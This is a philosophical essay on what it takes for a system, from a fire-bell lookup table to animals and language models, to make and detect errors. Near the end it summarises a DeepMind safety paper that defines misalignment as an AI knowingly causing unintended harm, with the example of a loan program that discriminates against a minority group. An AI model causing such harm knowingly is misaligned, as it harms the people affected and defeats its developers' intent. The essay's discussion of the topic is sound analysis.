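A simple circuit compares the gauge reading with the expected one and raises a flag if they differ. If the sensors report smoke but the valve has rusted shut, the pressure stays high and the flag goes up. The table contains nothing about rust, but in Bickhard's terms the stored expectation presupposes everything that must be true for the pressure to fall, including that the valve can move. A failed expectation indicates that at least one of these presuppositions is false. Bickhard treats such presuppositions as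 the basic form of representational content, even though they are only implicit in the system. On this account, a frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat rather than a fly.

This is much less than a full self-model, because the alarm doesn't represent its own table, its reliability or what it would do with other readings. Bickhard argues that a system can have pointers to its own possible states without representing them, so the column of expected pressures need not count as even a small self-model, although it concerns the results of the alarm's own actions. The alarm also doesn't need the concept of a mistake, which Davidson required. It needs more than the parity bit described earlier, which can register a change in the stored table but would never respond to a rusty valve.

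The alarm could also do all this with lookup tables. The comparison circuit needs only four rows, one for each combination of expected and actual pressure. Bickhard's argument therefore can't be an objection to storing outputs in a table. The original fire bell fails his test because it has no feedback. It never compares what happens after an output with anything it has stored. A mapping considered alone has no order in time, so it cannot detect errors, but a device that uses the mapping might.

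Even the improved alarm cannot detect the error we have discussed most. Suppose its chip still has the changed table, and the sensors give 011. The chip outputs 0, the valve stays closed, the pressure stays high as expected, and the alarm flags no error. So we have to ask which errors a system must be able to detect to be capable of error. If detecting some of its errors is enough, a system can also make errors it cannot detect.

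### Thermostats, toy cars and bacteria

An ordinary thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. A cold room is not the thermostat's mistake, although responding to a difference between a reading and a setting looks rather like error detection. If a nearby lamp warms the sensor to 25 °C while the room is at 15 °C, the reading is wrong, and the thermostat leaves the heating off because it has nothing to check the reading against.

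In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski make this point about the Watt governor, a mechanical device that controls the speed of a steam engine. Its parts carry information about the engine's speed, but it has no mechanism for dealing with errors in that information. They contrast it with a controller that compares two or more independent speed indicators and so can track their accuracy. We could improve the thermostat in the same way by adding a second thermometer away from the lamp. Or we could use Bickhard's method and have the thermostat signal an error if the reading hasn't risen half an hour after the heating comes on.

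Neither improvement would give the thermostat a standard of its own. Bickhard discusses Cummins's example of a toy car steered by a peg that slides along a slot in a card. The card is in effect a lookup table of steering angles for each point in the journey. If the slot matches the turns in a maze, the car gets through, but the assumption that it is *supposed* to comes from the observer. If the goal were to hit the wall at a certain point, the card that fits the maze would be the wrong one.

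Bickhard looks for standards that belong to the system itself, and finds them in processes that help to keep themselves going. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises its own wax and draws in fresh oxygen. A bacterium can also change what it does when conditions change. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it is increasing, and tumbles when the sugar is decreasing. For Bickhard, a process serves a function if it helps a self-maintaining system keep going. He rejects Millikan's appeal to ancestry because he thinks a system's history makes no difference to what it can do. A lion that came into existence by chance would behave exactly like a physically identical lion in a zoo.

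Bickhard's account therefore combines two requirements, and a system can meet one without the other:

| System | Registers a failed expectation? | Helps to keep itself going? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire bell with the changed table | no | no |
| Ordinary thermostat | no | no |
| Thermostat that checks whether the room warms up | yes | no |
| Candle flame | no | yes |
| Bacterium | doubtful | yes |
| Person pressing a light switch | yes | yes |

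The bacterium is a doubtful case because a drop in sugar may trigger its tumbling without any expectation having failed. Bielecka and Miłkowski think simple tracking of this kind can succeed without representation.

The thermostat in the third row can detect that the room has not warmed up, but this counts as a failure only because somebody wants a warm room, so detection doesn't create the standard. Bickhard agrees that the standard for an error lies outside the mapping from inputs to outputs, but he locates it in the survival of the system that uses the mapping.

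### Checking one representation against another

Bielecka and Miłkowski quote a passage in which Fodor compares himself to Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Fodor writes that he and Macbeth both make mistakes but "we are both in a position to recover", whereas a frog has no way of telling flies from pellets. Bielecka and Miłkowski read him as treating the ability to recover as evidence of what a creature's representations mean, and note that he didn't explore the idea much further. His remark is compatible with the frog making mistakes and never recovering from them.

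Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, made error detection one of four conditions for a mechanism that represents. The mechanism must contain something that resembles the structure of what it represents, use that resemblance to guide action, be able to do so without direct contact with the thing represented, and be able to detect when the representation is false. In his version of the toy car, a groove shaped like the track steers the wheels. He describes two ways to add error detection:

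- Sensors count how often the car bumps into the sides of the track. After a certain number of bumps, the car stops and selects a different groove.
- Before setting off, the car sends a miniature car round a miniature track and records how far it is from each side. During the real drive, it compares its actual distances with these predictions and stops if they differ too much.

The second method could reveal a bad groove before the car hits anything. It resembles predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its model of the world when the signals differ from the predictions. Gładziejewski (2016) argues that the models this theory describes are genuine representations, partly because they make error detection possible.

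A failed action doesn't always indicate a misrepresentation, though. Suppose a frog sees a real fly and flicks out its tongue, but a bird gets there first. Bielecka and Marcinów (2017) point out in *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology* that the action failed although the representation was correct, so a frog that treated this as a misrepresentation would learn the wrong lesson. Bickhard could reply that the frog had implicitly represented the situation as free of interfering birds, but Bielecka and Marcinów find it implausible that a frog's representations could cover every such possibility.

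They solve this by testing for internal consistency. If a frog's hearing indicates a fly but its eyesight indicates a bumblebee, something is wrong, and the frog can reject the less reliable source. They add that comparing an expectation with a result is arguably a consistency check too, which would make Bickhard's mechanism a special case of theirs. Bielecka had proposed a condition of this kind in a book that *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019) summarises. Bielecka and Miłkowski's chapter *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* describes the check as "purely computational", so a system can carry it out without already understanding what its states mean.

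A lookup table can perform this kind of check. For the fire bell's three sensors, engineers could add a column that gives 0 for 000 and 111, and 1 for the other six inputs. The new column marks every disagreement among the sensors. If all three ought to agree, a 1 means that at least one of them is wrong. Bielecka and Miłkowski would also require some later part of the system to use the discrepancy in a way that tracks how accurate the sensors are. The new column can't be used to detect that the old column's entry for 011 is wrong.

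Sources can pass a consistency check and all be wrong, as we saw with forecasts and betting prices. The check can even cause an error, as when an intruder blocks two of three smoke sensors and the majority overrules the one that still works. In *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* ("Is coherence a signpost to truth?", 2020), a Polish commentary on Bielecka's book, Gładziejewski examined the idea that coherence can produce false representations.

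Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, define a measure of misrepresentation that is "subjectively accessible", meaning that it uses only what is inside the system. It applies to systems that contain two models. A generative model gives the probabilities of various causes and of the signals they would produce. A recognition model works in the other direction, estimating the causes from the signals. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recognition model's estimate, q, and the probabilities that follow from the generative model, p. In the form that researchers commonly use for this kind of inference, it is

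D = Σ q(c) ln [q(c) / p(c)]

where the sum runs over the possible causes c. D is zero when the two models agree exactly, and positive otherwise.

Suppose that an alarm's generative model gives a probability of 0.0008 to a fire together with the readings 011, and 0.0002 to the same readings without a fire. Given those readings, the probability of a fire is therefore 0.0008 / 0.0010 = 0.8. Suppose also that the recognition model is a lookup table, and its entry for 011 gives a fire a probability of 0.5. Then

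D = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.22

Changing the entry to 0.8 reduces D to zero. The alarm can make this correction without further information about the building. In larger models, p is often too hard to calculate, but a system can still reduce D by minimising a quantity that differs from D by an amount that doesn't depend on q.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the generative model. If that model doesn't account for steam from the kitchen, both models may agree on 0.8 every time somebody boils pasta. D is then zero, even though the alarm is badly wrong about the kitchen. Kiefer and Hohwy also discuss a measure of objective misrepresentation, which depends on correspondence with the facts. The two measures can give different results, so a low internal prediction error is evidence that a system is right about the world, but it isn't what makes the system right.

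### Illusions and delusions

*Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in *Mind & Language*, rejects the requirement that a state R is a representation for a system S only if S can detect errors in occurrences of R. It argues that nothing motivates this requirement and that it is too strong because it excludes representations that researchers have proposed to explain visual illusions.

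Illusions are a problem for the condition that a system's state is a representation only if the system can detect its errors. A straight stick standing in water looks bent, and a natural explanation is that the visual system represents it as bent. The stick still looks bent after you run a finger along it and discover that it is straight. If the visual system can't detect this error, then under the condition its state is not a representation, and we can't explain the illusion this way.

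Defenders of the condition could reply that it applies to the whole person, who did detect the error by touch. That works for the stick, but an animal might have an illusion that it cannot check. Defenders could add that the animal would detect the error if it had better senses or the right training, but with enough such improvements a frog could learn to recognise pellets, and the condition would no longer exclude much.

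Bielecka and Miłkowski accept that people can't normally stop seeing the stick as bent. They distinguish such illusions from the misrepresentations their argument is about, which an agent can correct. This distinction protects their claim that learning from mistakes requires representation, but it doesn't show that the visual system fails to represent the stick as bent.

Bielecka and Marcinów are sympathetic to Bickhard's account but think it has trouble with delusions. They imagine a dog that constantly hallucinates a fly and may have completely lost the ability to detect the error. They conclude that such delusions are strictly impossible on Bickhard's account, because a system that can never detect its misrepresentations doesn't represent anything. To avoid this result, they add a history of selection to the account. On their view, the dog's representational mechanism evolved partly to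 correct errors and still has that function even if it can no longer perform it, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

This allows delusions to be false, but it gives up much of what made Bickhard's position distinctive. On this view, whether the dog misrepresents anything depends on its ancestry, which it knows nothing about, and Bickhard objected to Millikan's account for the same reason. A system can also misrepresent without being able to detect the error at the time, as long as it belongs to a line of systems that could detect such errors.

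### Mistakes that nobody has detected yet

Another objection is that a system can detect an error only if the error is already there. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe Alice, a student who waits for the 9:05 bus to her university, unaware that the service was cancelled the day before. Her false belief explains why a rational person would sit at a stop where no bus is coming. She is already wrong when she sits down, before the bus's failure to arrive can reveal her mistake.

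Gładziejewski accepts that we need to explain false representation before we can explain its detection. In his account, the car's groove is false when the track the car is driving on differs from the track the groove would successfully guide it along. Bump sensors aren't part of this definition, and removing them wouldn't change how badly the groove fits the track.

Bickhard's defenders can answer that their condition requires only the ability to detect errors. Alice can be wrong at nine o'clock because she is able to find out at ten past. On their view, the cancelled bus makes her belief false, and it is a belief because she can discover such things. This removes the circularity, but they still need a separate reason to think that only systems with this ability have representations, and the *Mind & Language* paper denies that there is one. Gładziejewski doesn't clearly commit himself to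 this restriction either. He writes that a genuinely representational mechanism needs the resources to detect its errors, but he presents his four conditions as jointly sufficient, not as individually necessary.

Requiring a detector may also lead to a regress, because detectors can be wrong. If the sprinkler's pressure gauge sticks, the flag may go up when the valve has worked. If the detector has to represent that an error has occurred, then by Bickhard's condition it would need a second detector for its own errors, which would need a third, and so on.

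Gładziejewski avoids this by denying that a system must represent an error to detect it. The bump counter only needs to respond reliably when the car is using a bad groove, without representing the groove as bad. Bickhard uses a similar idea against the old sceptical argument that we can never check a representation against the world because any check would rely on the same representation. On his account, the system only has to register whether it has entered the internal state it indicated. He accepts that it may get this wrong.

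These replies stop the regress, but they also show that detection can't be necessary for every kind of error. If the bump counter jams, it fails at its job and nothing in the car detects this. Adding a second counter to monitor the first wouldn't solve the problem, since the second could jam too. Every error-detecting system therefore relies on some part whose failures it can't detect. Bickhard can call such failures functional errors and keep his condition for representational ones, but then the fire bell's wrong entry can also be a functional error.

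### Learning from error

Much of the appeal of Bickhard's view comes from facts about learning. Animals learn from some of their mistakes, and a mistake can't guide an animal's learning unless it makes some difference inside the animal. Bickhard is therefore right that a complete theory of representation has to explain how systems detect their own errors. This supports the claim that a system can't learn from errors it can't detect, but not the stronger claim that it can't make such errors. For example, if a printed table of cubes lists the cube of 5 as 127 instead of 125, the entry is a misprint even though the table can't detect it.

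Something outside a system may also detect its errors. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that many trained neural networks detect no discrepancies once they are in use, because they no longer change. Such a network has improved because of its errors, but the training procedure detected them. We can say that the network learned from its mistakes only if we count the training procedure as part of the system. Similarly, selection can improve frogs' eyes over many generations without any frog noticing a mistake.

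Bickhard discounts cases like these. He holds that any "learning" in a system that can't detect its errors is pre-formed or pre-designed, and that a trained network sorts patterns without taking them to be about anything. This keeps the weak claim true, but partly by restricting what counts as learning. It seems safe to make the more modest claim that a system can improve without outside help only if it somehow registers that things have gone wrong.

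A system doesn't have to be aware that it is detecting an error. Bielecka and Miłkowski discuss experiments in which people hold back certain actions in response to masked signals, which they don't consciously perceive. Their behaviour changes, although they seem completely unaware of it. Bielecka and Miłkowski infer that mechanisms inside a person can correct misrepresentations without the person knowing there was anything to correct. If so, even learning from an error doesn't require thinking "I was wrong", and making an error without detecting it requires even less.

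## Whether making an error requires the concept of error

Holding a false belief may require more than misrepresenting something, even if people can correct some misrepresentations without noticing them. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson argues that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and that only a creature with language can have that concept. He defended much the same view in *Thought and Talk* (1975), where he held that nobody can believe anything without understanding the possibility of being mistaken. Bickhard required only that a system be able to register its failures, whereas Davidson requires the concept of error, the last of the four grades of self-relation distinguished at the start.

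### Davidson's argument

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say the dog believes the cat went up the oak. If so, an animal without language has a false belief.

Davidson raises two preliminary doubts. First, the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and a person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree. It is hard to see what could show which of these the dog believes. Second, to believe anything about a tree, the dog would need many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

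The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports replies to both of Davidson's doubts. David Armstrong held that when we say what a dog believes, we usually mean to identify the situation its belief is about, not the way the dog thinks of it. Other critics point out that no two people share all their background beliefs, so Davidson's second doubt seems to imply that no two people can have beliefs about the same thing. Davidson thought these doubts suggested only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

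His main argument is meant to show more:

1. A creature that has beliefs must be capable of surprise.
2. To be surprised, a creature must realise that something it believed was false, and this is a belief about a belief.
3. A creature that has beliefs must therefore have the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be true or false whatever the believer thinks.
4. Only a creature that communicates in a language can have this idea.
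5. Only such a creature can therefore have beliefs.

Davidson illustrates the second step with a coin. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, he must not only stop believing the coin is there but also notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now. He claims only that people must be able to think about their beliefs, not that they do so all the time.

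The fourth step is about disagreement. To disagree with someone about whether a lion is nearby, you must assume that you are both talking about the same place, and that there either is or isn't a lion there. Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate this with two monkeys that scream when they see lions. In poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a mistaken response. A monkey living alone might make the same mistake, but on Davidson's view it could never realise it.

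Davidson compares this to surveying. Someone bolted to one spot can tell an object's direction but often not its distance, while someone who can take sightings from two places can work out both. In the same way, two creatures that respond to an object and talk to each other can acquire the idea of how the object really is. Davidson offers an analogy because he has no proof that communication is the only way to acquire this idea: "I confess I do not know how to show this".

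### What follows for a lookup table

If Davidson is right, the fire bell with the changed table has no beliefs, so it doesn't falsely believe that the building is safe when it gives 0 for 011. It doesn't follow that 0 is the correct output. To conclude that the table makes no errors, we would also have to assume that every error is a false belief, but the misprint in the table of cubes is an error even if nobody has ever believed it.

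Davidson imagines someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains a missile's movements by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning left will help. He says this would be a mistake, since the missile moves as it does only because its builders had that desire and those beliefs. But we can still say that a missile has hit the wrong target if it follows a decoy flare. The builders' aim supplies the standard for error, which the missile doesn't need to understand.

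This leaves room for a weaker claim, that there can be errors only if *somebody* has the concept of error. That is plausible for misprints and missiles that miss, since people make texts and missiles for a purpose. Millikan would reject it, because she traces a frog's errors to natural selection, which has no concepts.

### Surprise without the concept of belief

A creature can be in many states without having a concept of them, as when a baby has a fever without knowing what a fever is. A natural objection is therefore that being surprised doesn't require the concept of surprise or of belief. Someone who expects a coin in their pocket and finds none might feel a jolt, drop the old belief and search the other pocket without thinking about beliefs.

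Davidson would say that this person was startled, not surprised. He can use the word that way, but then the first step of the argument needs more support. His reason for it is that if you believe there is a coin in your pocket, something could happen to change your mind. This shows that believers must be able to revise their beliefs, but a new belief can replace an old one without a third belief about either, as Davidson seems to allow when he says that surprise "involves a further step". He adds that nobody could have the large stock of beliefs that any belief requires without being open to surprise in the full sense, but he gives little argument for this. The capacity for surprise may show that a creature has beliefs without being necessary for having them.

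Tyler Burge objected more generally in 2010 that, as Bielecka and Miłkowski report it, Davidson's view makes representation too intellectual and may assume what it sets out to prove. Philosophers need to distinguish how things are from how a creature takes them to be in order to explain false belief. It is a further claim that the creature must be able to draw this distinction too. It may not need to, just as people spoke grammatically for thousands of years without the concept of a verb.

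Examples from perception make Burge's complaint more persuasive. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, imagines someone who falls because an optical illusion makes the twelve steps outside the house look like ten. This person has misrepresented the number of steps, even though nothing is wrong with their eyes or brain and no reasoning about truth is involved. It would be odd to say that a child too young to talk could have the same illusion without misrepresenting anything.

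Davidson could answer that perceiving is not believing. He accepts that a creature without language can discriminate colours and shapes, learn, and respond to new things as it did to similar ones before. That answer protects his claim about belief, but only by allowing that creatures without the concept of error might misrepresent things in a simpler way.

Young children are a difficult case even if we consider only beliefs. Davidson groups week-old infants with snails, and many people would agree. But most three-year-olds fail the standard false-belief test. They watch someone put an object away and leave, see somebody else move it, and then have to say where the first person will look for it. They tend to name its new location. Yet three-year-olds talk, and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. Davidson's defenders can say that he meant a less sophisticated concept, perhaps just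 the idea that what someone says may not be so, which a child who answers "No, it isn't!" seems to have. But if such a simple concept is enough, it is less obvious that only language could provide it.

Animals raise the same difficulty. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a dog searching the garden for a bone that its owner has already taken away. The obvious explanation is that the dog misrepresents where the bone is. Davidson grants that we have no general practical alternative to explaining animals' behaviour this way, but denies that the explanation is literally true, because it attributes a richer pattern of thought than the behaviour requires. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley agrees that an animal can act for its own reasons only if it can make mistakes, but argues that it can meet this condition in particular contexts without full conceptual abilities.

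### A solitary thinker

Donald Weiss invented a case that challenges the fourth step. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth, has no language and never meets another creature. People watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds he still can't hammer it into shape. He tries again more carefully, fails, paces and then sits still for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and succeeds.

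Davidson objects that Weiss's description assumes what it should prove, but agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. Arthur has never communicated with anybody, so Davidson has to deny that Arthur is surprised. He bases this denial entirely on the claim that only communication can give a creature the idea of being wrong, since nothing in Arthur's behaviour supports the denial.

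The surveying analogy doesn't help much, because a surveyor can take both measurements alone by walking from one point to the other. Arthur can similarly compare what he expected of the metal with what happened. Davidson might reply that this gives Arthur two different responses, with nothing to make either of them wrong. But a second creature only adds another response, and two monkeys can both mistake a lion for a gazelle. Davidson knows that agreement doesn't guarantee truth. He thinks communication matters partly because it depends on interaction with the world, but Arthur already interacts with the world.

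### Animals that monitor their own mistakes

Instead of asking what a concept of error requires, Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, asked what would be good evidence that an animal without language has any concepts at all. He proposed that we may reasonably attribute a concept of X, such as *tree*, to an animal that meets three conditions:

- It systematically tells some Xs from some things that are not Xs.
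- It can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so.
- It can learn from detecting them to tell the two apart better.

Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, but they recognise them only by an acid that dead ants give off. They can't tell a living ant covered in the acid from a dead one, so they would not meet the second condition. Young vervet monkeys may come closer to meeting it. They sometimes give the wrong alarm call for a predator and improve with time, although improvement alone doesn't show that they detected their mistakes.

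Allen argues that an animal can detect its own perceptual mistakes only if it has some internal standard to compare its perceptions with, and that we can reasonably call this standard a concept. He offers his conditions for attributing a concept to an animal, which include this ability, as evidence rather than as a definition. He compares them to blood on someone's socks, which may be a good reason to suspect murder but is no part of what murder is. So his proposal doesn't imply that an animal unable to detect its mistakes makes none.

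Meeting the conditions also does not show that an animal has the concept of error. The primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth found that vervet monkeys keep giving alarm calls to companions that have already seen the predator. The monkeys seem not to take account of what others know, so if they correct their own calls, they probably do so without a general idea of true and false belief.

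Researchers have also tested whether animals can tell when they are likely to be wrong. Crystal (2019) describes an experiment that he and Allison Foote published in 2007. Rats heard a noise and had to classify it as short or long. A correct answer earned a large reward and a wrong answer earned nothing. On some trials the rats could decline the test and receive a guaranteed three pellets. If a correct answer earned six pellets, a rat would do better by declining whenever its chance of being right was below one half.

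Foote and Crystal reasoned that if a rat knew whether it knew the answer, it would decline difficult tests most often and be least accurate on difficult tests it had to take. As the lengths became harder to tell apart, the rats declined more often and their accuracy fell. It fell further when they had to take the test. Crystal concludes that the results suggest that rats know about their own cognitive states.

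Jozefowiez, in *Metacognition in Animals*, explains that researchers rely on behavioural criteria of this kind because they can't ask animals how sure they are. But even supporters of animal metacognition, such as Smith, Beran and colleagues in *Animal Metacognition*, accept that simple learned associations could produce what looks like uncertainty monitoring in some experiments. A rat often gets no reward for answering after a noise of middling length, but it always gets some reward for declining. It could therefore learn to decline when it hears a middling noise, just as it learns to answer "short" when it hears a short one.

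A lookup table can produce the same pattern. Suppose noises shorter than 4 seconds count as short, and a device has a timer whose reading is equally likely to be exactly right, off by half a second in either direction, or off by a full second in either direction. The table maps readings below 4 to "short", readings above 4 to "long", and a reading of exactly 4 to "decline". If the device can't decline, it guesses when the reading is exactly 4.

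| Length of noise | How often the device declines | Accuracy when it chooses to answer | Accuracy when it has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.5 seconds | 20% | 75% | 70% |

A 3.5-second noise gives readings of 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 equally often. The device answers correctly on the first three and incorrectly on the last. On a reading of 4, it declines if it can and guesses if it can't, so the guesses lower its accuracy only on compulsory tests. The harder noise therefore makes the device decline more often, and its accuracy falls further on compulsory tests than on tests it can decline. The device does all this without representing its timer's reliability or its own chance of being right.

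This shows only that these two results can't rule out the possibility that rats work in the same way. Whichever explanation is correct, a rat that answers "short" to a long noise is wrong by the experimenters' standard.

### Being committed to getting things right

John Haugeland thought that people differ from simpler systems in holding themselves to a standard. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains his view in terms of two kinds of skill. Mundane skills let us recognise and deal with things, such as chess pieces or deer. Constitutive skills let us tell whether what we have found fits the standards for things of that kind.

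Suppose you see a deer in the distance, walk towards it and find a cow. The two sightings conflict only because you insist that deer don't turn into cows. Otherwise, there might have been a deer and then a cow. You must also be committed to this principle, because if you gave it up whenever two sightings broke it, no sighting could ever count against another. For Haugeland, being committed means refusing to tolerate a violation. You either find out what went wrong or, if that fails, give up that whole way of making sense of things.

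The chess-playing language models described earlier seem to lack this commitment, since they often made illegal moves despite containing the information needed to reject them. A committed player who noticed the conflict would stop and resolve it. On Haugeland's view, the models' illegal moves are presumably not errors in the full sense, though they still break the rules of chess.

Haugeland thought biology could not provide this full sense of error. He imagined a bird species that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of them were poisonous. A healthy bird rejects a rare harmless yellow butterfly. Haugeland held that there are no grounds for saying the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, since the bird is doing just what normal birds do.

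Toribio replies that the bird did make a mistake. It treated the butterfly as dangerous because yellow had been a reliable sign of poison, but this time the sign was wrong. Toribio calls this mindless misrepresentation, and distinguishes it from both malfunction and what she calls cognitive error. In her example of cognitive error, Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, but he says that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons and say that he should have done better, but we can't do either with the bird.

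On this account, a commitment to getting things right explains why we hold someone responsible for an error, but errors can occur without that commitment. Toribio supports the distinction with a legal case from Sudan. Ngok Keir heard a noise in a field, thought it was a marauding monkey and threw his spear, killing a woman who was cutting grain. The court found him not guilty because his belief was reasonable in the circumstances, but he still made a mistake.

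Haugeland's account also has trouble with mistakes in the standards themselves. According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, he treats a change in the constitutive standards as a change of game, so the old standards can prove unworkable but never false. If we discovered that all the things we call cats had always been robots, his account would require us to say that there had never been any cats. It seems much more natural to say that there were cats all along and everyone, however committed to getting things right, had been wrong about what they were.

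## What a model of itself adds to a system's errors

Joe the logician reasoned wrongly about St. Louis and London, and the bird wrongly rejected a harmless butterfly, but only Joe could have reviewed his reasoning. His ability to think about his own thinking must make some difference. A simple case is the chip described earlier, which holds the fire bell's table and a duplicate that it uses to forecast its own outputs. Suppose a particle strike can change the entry for 011, whose majority value is 1, in either copy.

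| Output for 011 | Forecast for 011 | Is the output wrong? | Is the forecast wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | yes | no |

The output is wrong if it differs from the majority vote the engineers wanted, and the forecast is wrong if it differs from the output. When the output is 1 and the forecast is 0, the bell rings as it should and the chip is wrong only about itself, which is a kind of error the original fire bell could not make.

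The duplicate also makes correction possible, because a circuit can raise a flag when the output and the forecast differ. But the flag doesn't show which of them to change, and when both are 0, as in the earlier example, the circuit raises no flag.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

A system that represents its own actions can also plan them, and plans are central to how psychologists define human error. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of the US patient-safety report *To Err Is Human*, gives the psychologist James Reason's definition of an error as the failure of a planned series of mental or physical activities to achieve its intended outcome, when the failure is not due to chance.

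James Reason classifies errors by whether the failure was in the plan or in carrying it out. A doctor who chooses the right drug but writes 10 mg instead of 1 mg has made a slip, because the doctor did not intend that action. Forgetting something is a lapse. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because the diagnosis was wrong has made a mistake, because the action went as planned but the plan was bad. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason recounts a slip from the *Spectator* of 1711, in which Will Honeycombe picked up an odd pebble to give to a friend, looked at his watch, and a little later threw the watch into the Thames and pocketed the pebble.

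Reason calls behaviour without a prior intention to act an automatism "rather than an error". The fire bell has no intentions, so its silence can't be an error by this definition. But Reason was classifying human failures, and we can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing which kind of failure produced it. *Reducing number entry errors* describes how a wrong figure might get into an expenses claim. The claimant might hit the wrong key (a slip), pick up the wrong receipts (a mistake) or want more money (a violation). In all three cases, the figure differs from what the claimant should have entered.

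The same terms apply to the engineer who programmed the fire bell. Typing 0 for the input 011 by accident would be a slip. Typing it because they believed only the first sensor was reliable would be a mistake, and typing it because an arsonist had bribed them would be a violation. The chip would hold the same eight bits in all three cases.

A machine might need much less than a human mind to make errors of roughly Reason's kind. Suppose a chess program stores the moves it is going to play and the position it expects to reach. If a fault makes it send a different move, it has done something like a slip. If it plays the stored moves and loses a rook because it overlooked a reply, it has done something like a mistake. Someone who saw only the moves might not be able to tell which had happened, but a programmer would need to know because the two problems have different fixes.

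### Harm that the system did not know about

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a mistake by what the AI system knew rather than what it intended. They call a harmful output a mistake if the system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance, and causes a power cut. If a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, they call this misalignment.

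The fire bell knows nothing in the everyday sense of "know", so if its silence lets a building burn down and nobody wanted that, the silence is a mistake by DeepMind's definition. It can't be an error by Reason's definition, though. Reason wanted to explain how people's plans fail, while Shah and colleagues wanted to group risks by the precautions that would reduce them. Their definition also requires harm, so it doesn't cover a misprint that nobody uses.

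However, Shah and colleagues use "know" in a much broader sense. They count a system as knowing the reason for its harmful output if the reason is "intrinsic", meaning that the system could in principle predict it, so it is present in the system or its training process. The system doesn't have to be able to state the reason. It is enough that researchers could train a probe to find it in the system's internal activity. A loan program that rejects more applicants from a minority group can count as misaligned in this sense, because part of the program responds to whether applicants belong to that group. By contrast, if a system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and it hasn't been told so, the joke is a mistake.

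This broader sense makes the fire bell hard to classify. If an intruder blocks two sensors and the intact table gives 0, the reason for the silence lies outside the chip, so the silence is a mistake. But if the changed table gives 0 for 011, the reason is a bit stored in the chip. If the reason only has to be present in the system, the bell "knew" and is misaligned. If the system must also be able to predict the reason, the silence is a mistake, because a lookup table predicts nothing. Shah and colleagues were writing about large models that learn from data, so they didn't need to decide this case.

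They also hold that you can tell whether a model is misaligned on particular inputs by examining the model alone, but that you have to look at how people use it to identify mistakes. The first claim seems too strong for the fire bell, because the chip alone doesn't show what its designers wanted.

### Checking an answer after giving it

People check from time to time that their actions are going as intended, and Reason includes this monitoring among the stages of carrying out an action. Language models can also check their own answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) explains why this requires more than the process that produced the answer. If a model always gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, consulting the same probabilities again can never show that another answer was better. To detect an error, the model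 needs a partly separate assessment that can disagree with its choice. The paper compares this to the difference between recall and recognition, since people who can't recall a fact may still recognise that a suggested answer is wrong.

The main test used Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question, judged whether its answer was correct, and then answered again. Its first answers were right 75.5% of the time, leaving about 1,770 wrong. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always changed it, though only about a third of the changed answers were right. Overall accuracy rose to 79.2%.

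The model's judgement of its first answers did not affect whether they were right or wrong, because the researchers scored those it endorsed and those it rejected against the same reference answers. Checking helped the model replace some of its errors, but most remained.

The model's internal states also contained information that its reports left out. A probe could partly predict which changed answers would be right, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence scored 0.52. The probe's advantage was modest, but it was larger when the researchers gave the model wrong answers it had not produced.

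*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found a similar gap in what models report about tip-of-the-tongue states, in which people know a word but can't produce it. Across 14 models, the number of such states a model reported ranged from 4 to 1,468, while a count based on behaviour ranged only from 132 to 521. Signals derived from the models distinguished failures from successes better than chance, with scores between 0.52 and 0.84. But the average failure rate of five other models on the same item predicted failure better than any probe. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, since the probe may only be detecting that a question is hard.

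### When the self-assessment is wrong

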